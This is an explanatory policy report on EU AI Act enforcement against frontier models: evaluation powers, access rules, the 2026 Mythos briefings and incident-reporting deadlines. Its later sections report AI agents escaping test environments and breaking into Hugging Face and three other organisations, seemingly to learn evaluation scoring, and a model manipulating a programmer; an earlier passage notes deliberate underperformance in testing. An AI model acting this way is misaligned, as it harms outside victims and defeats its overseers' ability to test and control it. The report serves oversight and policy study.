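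According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began. But it didn't announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was nobody to send an alert for the first ten months.

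The panel can meet at short notice. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Most members are academics, and the Commission appoints them for renewable 24-month terms.

### When the AI Office may test a model itself

The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds, after consulting the Board:

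- (a) to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- (b) to investigate EU-level systemic risks of a model with systemic risk, "in particular following a qualified alert"

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, argues that access to a model should be a last resort. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) similarly describes requests, evaluations and orders as powers designed to escalate in sequence. This order applies under ground (a), where the Office must first make a request and find the answers insufficient. Ground (b) has no such condition, and its words "in particular" make an alert one possible trigger, not a requirement. In the hospital case, the Office could therefore begin preparing a test straight after the briefing.

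Ground (b) covers only models with systemic risk. To investigate the 40-billion-parameter model on this ground, the Commission would first have to establish that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category, most likely by designating it.

The Board gives its opinion but has no veto. Article 92 sets no deadline for consulting the Board and does not specify how much the Office must tell it. Describing the hospital flaw in full to representatives of 27 member states would make the flaw more likely to leak before the product's maker fixed it. The Office could avoid this by describing what the model can do without naming the product.

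Before it requests access, the Office may open a structured dialogue under Article 92(7) to learn about the company's internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The dialogue is a good time to agree on practical matters such as which version to test and how to protect the weights. A company could also use the talks to delay the test, so the Office should set an end date at the start.

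### What access the Commission can demand

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission gained the power to evaluate models.

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission requests access through a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. Access may include:

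- an API
- internal access and the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running
- every level of access that the provider's employees have

The list is not exhaustive, but the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. API access could be enough to find out whether a model can take over a simulated network. Evaluators would need the weights to study how the model works internally or to retrain it so that it stops refusing requests. Access to the hosting infrastructure would help them judge whether someone could steal the weights.

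Uuk (2026) welcomed this wide access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He cited a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in which METR warned that its setup was not robust to deliberate underperformance by the model and that it lacked information important for interpreting the results.

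The Commission's decision can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much text it can process in a given time). Cyber tests need high throughput. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges. Ten attempts at that limit would use a billion tokens, and finishing them in five days would require an average of about 2,300 tokens per second. A provider could therefore make the test useless by imposing a low rate limit, without formally refusing it. For this reason, Article 2 prohibits technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation.

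Uuk wanted the regulation to state that access covers the model both before and after safety mitigations are added, but the adopted text mentions neither version. The Commission could argue that training a model to refuse hacking tasks is a constraint that impedes evaluation of its abilities. If the company's researchers use a version without refusals, the text's reference to employees' access also supports a request for that version. The Commission's decision should still name the version it wants, because the company could otherwise provide only the public one and dispute what the Commission meant.

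### Switching off the provider's logs

Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable logs that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this power because a provider that can read the evaluators' prompts can work out what they are looking for and adjust the model before the test is over.

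CCIA Europe asked the Commission to remove it. The association pointed out that Article 55(1)(d) requires providers to protect their models, and that providers need logs to monitor security. It suggested confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments instead.

Both concerns are reasonable. Turning off all logging on a computer that holds the weights of a leading model would be reckless, because a thief with an evaluator's password might go unnoticed. The words "to the extent necessary" allow a narrower order. For example, the provider could log who signs in and how much data leaves the system, but not the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers.

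The Commission should also keep full logs of its own, so its evaluators would notice if the model tried to contact anyone outside the test.

### Who carries out the tests

The AI Office can use its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. To judge whether an expert is independent, Article 3 of the regulation requires the Commission to take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
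- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission
- contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months

None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. If a security researcher's contract with OpenAI ended eight months before the evaluation, the Commission must consider the contract but could still appoint her. The Commission may also consider a contract that ended 14 months before, because of the words "at least".

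This flexibility is useful because few people have tested the most capable models, and some of them gained their experience while working with developers. It also makes the safeguard weaker than in other fields. Uuk noted that the European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He proposed letting experts move directly from AI companies into evaluation until 2 August 2028, and applying stricter rules after that. He also proposed barring experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an appointment, so that they would not write favourable reports to get a job. Article 3 contains neither the transitional period nor the 12-month ban.

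Experts must also protect confidential information, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. This matters a great deal if they receive a model's weights, because an expert's laptop may be easier to break into than the provider's data centre.

Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to find experts. It can call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list from which it later appoints people without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procedure under the EU's financial rules. In an urgent case, direct appointment and the standing list are probably the fastest.

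CCIA Europe objected to the Commission appointing experts directly from the panel, partly because the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models. That argument is weak, since Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. The association also raised a more serious concern about impartiality, because a panel member who voted for an alert might want the test to confirm it. The Commission could reduce this problem by choosing members who did not help write the alert.

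### How the rules changed after consultation

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The comparison below relies on passages of the draft quoted by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, and on the responses from Uuk and CCIA Europe.

| Subject | Draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for giving access | Not among the items the decision had to specify | The decision must set one |
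| Provider's logs | The Commission could have them disabled and removed | The Commission can have them disabled |
| Look-back for contracts | 12 months | At least 12 months |
| Declarations of interest | Not required | Every appointed expert must make one |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal procedure | The provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Usual selection method | An open and transparent procedure | A call for expressions of interest, with an optional standing list |

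The last three changes responded to real gaps, but the provider's right to object is limited. If a provider objects that an expert does not meet the criteria, the Commission may dismiss the expert only if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove it. The clause also refers to the wrong paragraph, apparently by mistake, which could lead to legal disputes.

The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026), whose members work for insurers and pension providers that use these models, strongly supported the rules on experts, although other respondents wanted changes.

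Uuk asked for evaluations long enough to match a model's complexity and for published summaries of the findings, but Articles 2 to 4 include neither. The Commission can set a generous time limit itself, so the lack of a minimum duration need not be a problem. The lack of a duty to publish is more serious, because outsiders may never learn that a test took place or whether it was any good.

### Choosing between speed, depth and legal force

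The times below are estimates, because the Act sets no standard duration for any of these steps.

| Step | Likely time | What the Office can learn | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | Days to weeks | What the company is willing to explain | General duty to cooperate |
| Request for information | Weeks | What the company's records contain | Binding deadline, with possible fines |
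| Structured dialogue | Weeks | Details of internal tests and safeguards | General duty to cooperate |
| Voluntary access | Days to months | How the version on offer behaves | Depends on the agreement |
| Article 92 evaluation | Months | How the model behaves in the Office's own tests | Binding decision, with possible fines for refusing access |

An attacker can work much faster than any of these procedures. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* warns that advanced AI can create exploits in minutes or hours.

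In the hospital case, the most urgent task is therefore to make sure the product's maker fixes the flaw, which does not require an Article 92 evaluation. The Office could ask about the fix on the first day and request the test records in the first week. At the same time, it could consult the Board and start looking for experts. Its own test would come too late to help with this flaw, but it could show whether the model can do the same to other products and whether the safeguards would stop a customer from trying.

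Voluntary access can be both fast and deep. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026. The Commission did not need to use its power to examine models under Article 92 because the companies agreed. The news report wrongly attributes that power to Article 55, which only sets out providers' duties. However, a company that gives access voluntarily can negotiate over the timing and the version, while a formal decision would settle both. Voluntary tests can still give the Office grounds for a formal evaluation.

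### The AI Office's capacity

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Other reports give different staff numbers. The Next Web describes a 36-person team when enforcement began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 people in the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more positions expected in 2027. If all of those were filled, the two units would have about 111 people. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

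The AI Office has been slow to fill its senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AISI but still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser. He works on testing and evaluating models and is known for research on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. The Office will also need people who specialise in hacking.

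The Commission's public statements about the Office's capacity give staff numbers but no budget for testing. Building the tests probably costs more than running the models. A hard test can take months to build, as AISI's Zero Energy range did, so the Office has to fund that work well in advance if it wants tests that providers have not seen before.

Outside contractors can do some of the examination for the European Commission. The Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. This part is relevant to hacking because a model that attacks a network works as an agent.

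ENISA can add knowledge of European networks and software flaws, and it already supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs. The EU is a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and others. Christoph reports that the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation. These would let the AI Office compare its results with AISI's and avoid building every test from scratch. Sharing a provider's confidential information with AISI is harder, because Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange it with foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements, and AISI is not a regulator.

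### Relying on developers' own tests

Martino Lena also argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules. This criticism is largely fair, because signatories write their own scenarios and run many of the tests themselves. If a company never considers an attack on hospitals, its documents may not prompt the Office to consider one.

The Commission says it can check what it is told about a capability. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in spring 2026 that once enforcement began, the Commission would secure access to Mythos if it needed to, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. On 11 September he said that the Act was now "fully enforced" and that the Commission could evaluate models and demand mitigation, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission has also asked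 providers about external evaluation in its requests for information.

This section describes what the Commission can do more than what it has done so far. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and was assessing the replies (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Office had then held its powers for only four months, and it could have begun evaluating another model without announcing it. ENISA's tests are a partial exception to the reliance on developers, although they depended on the companies' consent.

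The criticism would be much weaker if the Office tested one leading model thoroughly and published a summary comparing its results with the provider's. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such teams could see a new ability before anyone wrote a briefing about it. They would probably need the companies' consent or a new law, because an Article 92 request must state a purpose and set a period for access, and was not designed for a permanent presence. Officials who work beside a company's staff every day might also become reluctant to criticise them.

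## The Claude Mythos briefings of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August, so for almost four months officials could not require Anthropic to answer their questions about the model. By 10 September ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5. ENISA does not appear to have published any results since.

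| Period in 2026 | What Anthropic told EU officials | Versions of Mythos they could test | What the Commission could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 April | Nothing on the public record beyond the announcement | None | Nothing |
| 15 April to 28 May | Technical details of the model's cyber capabilities and risks | None | Nothing |
| 29 May to 11 June | That ENISA could have access, on terms still to be agreed | None | Nothing |
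| 12 June to 1 August | Talks about access continued, but their content is not public | None | Nothing |
| 2 August to early September | Not public | None reported | Requests for information and for access to models |
| From 10 September | Not public | Mythos 5, but at first not the newer Mythos 5.1 | The same |

### The announcement and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The software's maintainers had already fixed these flaws.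 For many that remained open, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

Anthropic did not plan to release the preview to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

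Anthropic gave two main reasons for limiting access to the model. It still needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it wanted defenders to fix their software before other developers had similar models. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many competitors would catch up within 6 to 12 months and said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

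These are good reasons to keep such a model from the public, but they do not explain why a public cybersecurity agency should wait. Anthropic's requirement that new partners first meet its security standards is more relevant to an agency, because anyone who broke into the agency's account could also use the model.

By 7 April, Anthropic had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US government officials. In its announcement, Anthropic did not mention any talks with the EU.

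### What the Commission learned in April and May

Commission officials met Anthropic on 15 April, eight days after the announcement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, which draws on reports by AFP and Reuters. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had "received certain information". More meetings were planned.

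Two days later Regnier pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice. He said the Code obliges signatories to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". This is broadly right, since signatories begin their risk work during development. But signing the Code is voluntary, and in April the Commission could not enforce the Act's own duties.

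Regnier's wording also left open whether the preview was on the EU market. The preview was clearly commercial, because Anthropic planned to charge partners once their free credits ran out, so the answer depended mainly on whether any partner used it in the EU. That became more likely in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, although it did not name the countries.

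On 4 May Valdis Dombrovskis, the European commissioner for the economy, said that Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on "technical details around cyber capabilities and the risk" of the preview, as Brice and Strupczewski reported for Reuters. The Commission was now assessing the possible implications for EU policies and legislation. The Reuters report does not make clear when the briefing took place or whether Anthropic handed over any test records.

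The Commission does not seem to have published that assessment. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, described some of its thinking on 6 May at a hearing of the European Parliament's internal market committee. According to IAPP, she said the Office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities". She also said the model's hacking skills had grown because its other capabilities had, so other models would soon have those skills too.

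Sioli told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not yet given the Office access to the model, so its analysis must have relied on what the company had said and on evidence from others. She added that Anthropic would fall under her office's jurisdiction when the Commission's powers began in August.

### The complaints from Parliament and the banks

Anthropic declined the committee's invitation to the hearing, reportedly because it came at short notice. The same month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web.

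The letter complained about access and about outdated rules. Anthropic could have solved the access problem in a week by giving ENISA an account, but only lawmakers can update the rules.

Some people at the hearing were less worried than others. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already using less sophisticated models to fix their own flaws. He expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". Despina Spanou, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, wanted governments and companies to get the basics of cybersecurity right, whichever model came next. Both points are sensible, but neither covers how the EU would find out what the next model could do.

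Banks had a more immediate problem because they must by law manage the risks to their own computer systems. Brice and Strupczewski reported on 4 May that no European bank had access to Mythos, while JPMorganChase had been a partner from the start. In mid-April, Anthropic was reportedly ready to offer the model to British banks, and officials and bankers outside the United States worried that they would get less information than their American counterparts.

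European banks still benefited from Project Glasswing, because they use many of the same operating systems and browsers that its partners were repairing, but they could not use Mythos to check software they had written themselves. Some looked for alternatives. The French bank BNP Paribas, for example, expanded its partnership with the Paris developer Mistral AI to prepare for powerful cyber models, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

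### OpenAI's offer

On 11 May Politico reported that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI about a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer access. He said the company had also begun contacting member states to help defend European institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure.

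IAPP's headline says OpenAI "grants" access, but the article describes only an offer and talks. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had later received access to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and then GPT‑6 Astra by 10 September. It is unclear when ENISA got access to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, or whether that was the model Osborne had offered.

The offer probably put some pressure on Anthropic by showing that a leading developer was willing to let the EU use a model with strong hacking skills. It was also good publicity for OpenAI, and it did not commit the company to telling the AI Office about weaknesses in its own safeguards.

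### The offer to ENISA

On 19 May, Virkkunen said that the EU was engaging "closely" with the developers of such models (Newman, 2026, *EU engages 'closely' with frontier models on cyber risk, digital chief says*). Ten days later, Commission representatives met Anthropic in San Francisco. The company then invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA would be the first EU agency to join Project Glasswing, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

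ENISA did not yet have Mythos in early June, although several headlines suggested it did. The EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model, and it had not agreed on terms with Anthropic. Heise, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. This is a serious matter for a cybersecurity agency because its prompts and files could reveal which systems it considers weak.

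In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cites a source close to the talks who said the priority was a framework guaranteeing secure access. The Commission publicly welcomed the "potential future access" and said it needed a clear picture of the risks. Pisonero Hernández also reports that Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

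### How the US export order affected access

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos 5, to the public a few days earlier. To make sure it complied, the company switched both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

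Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the problem narrow and disagreed that it justified recalling the models. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to an order that shut out Europeans because of their nationality.

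On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, according to DW. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) quotes the Commission's confirmation the next day that the invitation to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". The Commission planned to intensify its talks with Anthropic.

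The export order explains only part of the delay. It was in force for 18 days, but more than 100 days passed between Anthropic's offer and the confirmation that ENISA had access. Anthropic also said the order did not affect its other models. If so, the order did not prevent ENISA from using the older Mythos Preview in June, and the unfinished negotiations over terms are a more likely reason for the delay.

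The restrictions on Mythos 5 also remained after the order ended. After 30 June the model was still available only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It is unclear how much this was Anthropic's choice and how much the US government still expected it.

The Commission's new powers would not have solved this problem. If the export order had still been in force in August, a formal demand for Mythos 5 would have required Anthropic to break US law. The Commission might have fined the company, but it could not have lifted the American ban. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) made a similar point about the Commission's cybersecurity plan of 7 July, which consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models.

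### What happened after ENISA gained access

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. This was 39 days after the Commission gained its powers, so the threat of a formal demand may have helped, but The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement.

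Techzine reports that ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes. The exact terms are not public, so it is hard to tell what the agency can learn. Searching European software for flaws is plainly defensive, but measuring how much the model would help a ransomware group requires testers to act like attackers, which the terms might not allow. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA received, and a version with strong filters might refuse many of the tasks in such a test.

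News outlets have reported that ENISA has access, but not that the AI Office does. The AI Office, not ENISA, supervises Anthropic under the AI Act. ENISA could pass its findings to the Commission, but it is not publicly known whether its agreement with Anthropic allows this.

As of early December, there appears to be no published report on ENISA's tests of either company's model. The tests may still have been useful. If ENISA found flaws in software that European hospitals use, it would have good reason to withhold the details until someone fixed them. It could still publish a general account of its methods and the model's success rate.

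The evidence on later releases is also thin:

- **GPT‑6 Astra:** OpenAI released it on 3 September, and ENISA had access about a week later at most. Whether OpenAI briefed the EU before the release is not publicly known. The Next Web contrasts this speed with the five months that Mythos took, but the comparison flatters OpenAI somewhat, because its model was already on sale.
- **Mythos 5.1:** ENISA did not have this version when Regnier confirmed its access to Mythos 5, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) also reported.
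- **Mythos 5.2:** Anthropic released it in November. There is no public sign that the company briefed the EU beforehand or gave ENISA early access.

ENISA may have gained access to the newer versions without any announcement. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its programme for security professionals into three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1 and future models. It planned to move existing Glasswing members into one of these tiers. If ENISA joined Glasswing as planned, it should have moved with them, but neither ENISA nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed this.

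### Why the UK institute had access earlier

AISI was one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. It also helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June release. Anthropic named AISI and the US government among the testers, but no EU body.

| | UK AISI | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Tested it and published results | No reported access |
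| Fable 5 before release | Tested its safeguards | Not among the testers Anthropic named |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access by September, according to a source cited by Techzine | No access for ENISA on 10 September |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Tested it with cyber safeguards off and published results | ENISA tested it, but has not published results |
| Legal power to demand access | None under the AI Act | The Commission has had it since 2 August 2026 |

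AISI got further than the Commission even though it has no power under the AI Act to compel Anthropic, so the law cannot explain the difference. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission seems to have explained it publicly, but there are three plausible reasons.

The first is that AISI already had cyber ranges and staff who knew how to run them, while the EU still had to work out how to use Mythos securely. The European Commission has since announced that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, will build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. Techzine reports that it should be ready by the end of 2026. A separate EU evaluation capacity, meant to support the AI Office, is due in 2027.

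The second is that AISI is a research organisation and cannot fine the companies it tests. A developer may be more willing to show an unfinished model to such a body than to the Commission, which might later use the results against the developer. This could also help explain why Anthropic made its offer to ENISA rather than the AI Office, although ENISA's expertise in software flaws is enough to explain the choice.

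Politics may also have mattered. Anthropic wrote in its April announcement that "the US and its allies" must keep a decisive lead in AI, though this does not single out Britain, since most EU countries are American allies too. But an arrangement with one government is simpler than one with the Commission, an EU agency and 27 member states.

AISI's position is less secure than it looks. The US order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, so it cut off British testers from Mythos 5. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December, again gave outsiders detailed evidence about leading models, but AISI depends on the companies continuing to give it access.

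### What the briefings were worth

The briefings gave the EU no early warning, as far as the public record shows. Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April, and Commission officials first met the company eight days after the public announcement. Anthropic could have warned them in March without sharing the model.

Once the meetings began, they were useful for some questions. Sioli concluded, without needing to run tests, that other models would soon have similar skills. That conclusion was important for policy and proved right within months.

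A briefing was not enough to settle other questions, because officials could not check whether Anthropic had vetted its partners or whether its safeguards were improving. They could compare some of Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability with AISI's published results. Those results were probably the best independent evidence available to the EU before September, but they did not cover European hospitals, banks or power companies.

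The Commission would be in a stronger position in a briefing like April's today, because if Anthropic declined to answer a question, officials could follow up with a formal request and a deadline. They would need to find out early which version of the model the company is describing and whether anyone in the EU already uses it. If no one does, Anthropic could argue that the model is not on the EU market and that the Commission has no right to demand more.

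## Reporting serious incidents and the agent breaches of 2026

When a model with systemic risk is involved in a serious incident, its provider must report the incident to the AI Office. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the report "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The reporting duty had its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. OpenAI reported its breach to the AI Office. It is unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal incident report, and the published dates are too vague to show whether either company met the Code's deadline.

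### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
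- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition refers to AI systems, but Article 55 binds the providers of models. The mismatch makes little difference for agents, because an agent is a model connected to tools and therefore a system.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition quite broad. If an agent locks a hospital out of its records and a patient dies because treatment comes too late, the death counts. But the list of harms does not mention cyberattacks or unauthorised access, so a break-in is a serious incident under the Act only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

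### The Code's deadlines

Commitment 9 of the Code, as Zacherl reproduces it, covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to internal testing, but signatories have committed to report incidents from that stage too. They have also committed to staff and fund this work at a level appropriate to the severity of the incident and their model's role in it.

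| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

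The deadline for reporting a breach is shorter than for a death, probably because an intruder may still be active and the authorities may be able to limit the damage.

The period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances. It refers to "business days" elsewhere but only to "days" here, so a signatory should count weekends.

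The initial report must cover:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved, and the available evidence of its role
- what the signatory has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

A full root cause analysis can come later, and the signatory notes in the report anything it does not yet know. An unfinished investigation is therefore a poor reason to miss the deadline.

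Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Suppose a signatory learns on Monday 3 August 2026 that its agent has broken into another company's servers. It must file the initial report by Saturday 8 August. If it files that day, the first update is due by 5 September. If it resolves the incident on 30 September, the final report is due by 29 November.

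The Code does not make clear when an incident counts as resolved. A signatory might choose the day it shut the agent down, even if the victim is still replacing passwords a month later. It would be sensible for the signatory to state in its first report what it will treat as resolution.

These deadlines bind only providers that have signed the Code. Other providers must still report without undue delay, and the Commission would probably compare their timing with the Code's deadlines. A non-signatory that took three weeks to report a cyberattack would have to explain why it needed so much longer than its competitors.

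### Is a breach without lasting harm reportable?

Suppose an agent breaks into a company's servers and reads some files, and the company removes it and restores everything within two days. Nobody is hurt. Under the Act alone, the developer could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report.

The critical infrastructure ground would almost certainly not apply, because the disruption has to be irreversible. Harm to property is more arguable, since rebuilding servers can cost a great deal, but the Act doesn't specify whether that cost counts or how high it must be.

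Fundamental rights are the most promising ground. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and a developer may have infringed data protection law if its agent copied customer records, even if the victim lost nothing permanently. This argument fails if the agent read only technical files, so the developer needs to find out quickly what the agent read and whose data it was.

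The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. On a narrow reading, the five-day deadline applies only if the breach also led to a harm listed in Article 3(49). On a wider reading, a serious breach is itself a serious incident. The wider reading fits the Code better, because the drafters added breaches to a list of deadlines whose other entries closely follow the harms in Article 3(49). But a voluntary code cannot extend a legal definition, so a court might find that a signatory had broken the Code but not the Act.

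In practice, a signatory should report a serious breach within five days, because the Commission checks whether signatories follow the Code and reporting carries little legal risk. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to a recital in the Code under which reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The recital removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against reporting, although a report can still lead to awkward questions.

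### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The Act doesn't mention near misses, and the Code does not require an incident report for them. As Hennis explains, the Code does require signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks. Signatories must also reassess their Framework and update the Model Report if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

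The AI Office can therefore learn about a near miss from an updated Model Report, but probably much later than from an incident report. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer during a UK government test in July 2026, which was arguably a near miss. If Anthropic's risk assessment had assumed that the model would not do this, the company would have had reason to revise its Model Report. The five-day deadline would not have applied.

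This gives companies some room to avoid reporting. A company that classifies a break-in as a near miss gains weeks or months, and the AI Office may not question the decision because it doesn't know about the event. The company should at least record who made the decision and on what evidence.

### The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

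Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

The public record is better on OpenAI's breach than on Anthropic's:

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| When the company learned of it | By 22 July at the latest | Unclear |
| When the public learned of it | By 22 July | By 26 August at the latest |
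| When the AI Office learned of it | By 26 August at the latest; exact date unclear | Unclear |
| Formal incident report | Yes | Unclear; Anthropic gave the Office documents voluntarily |

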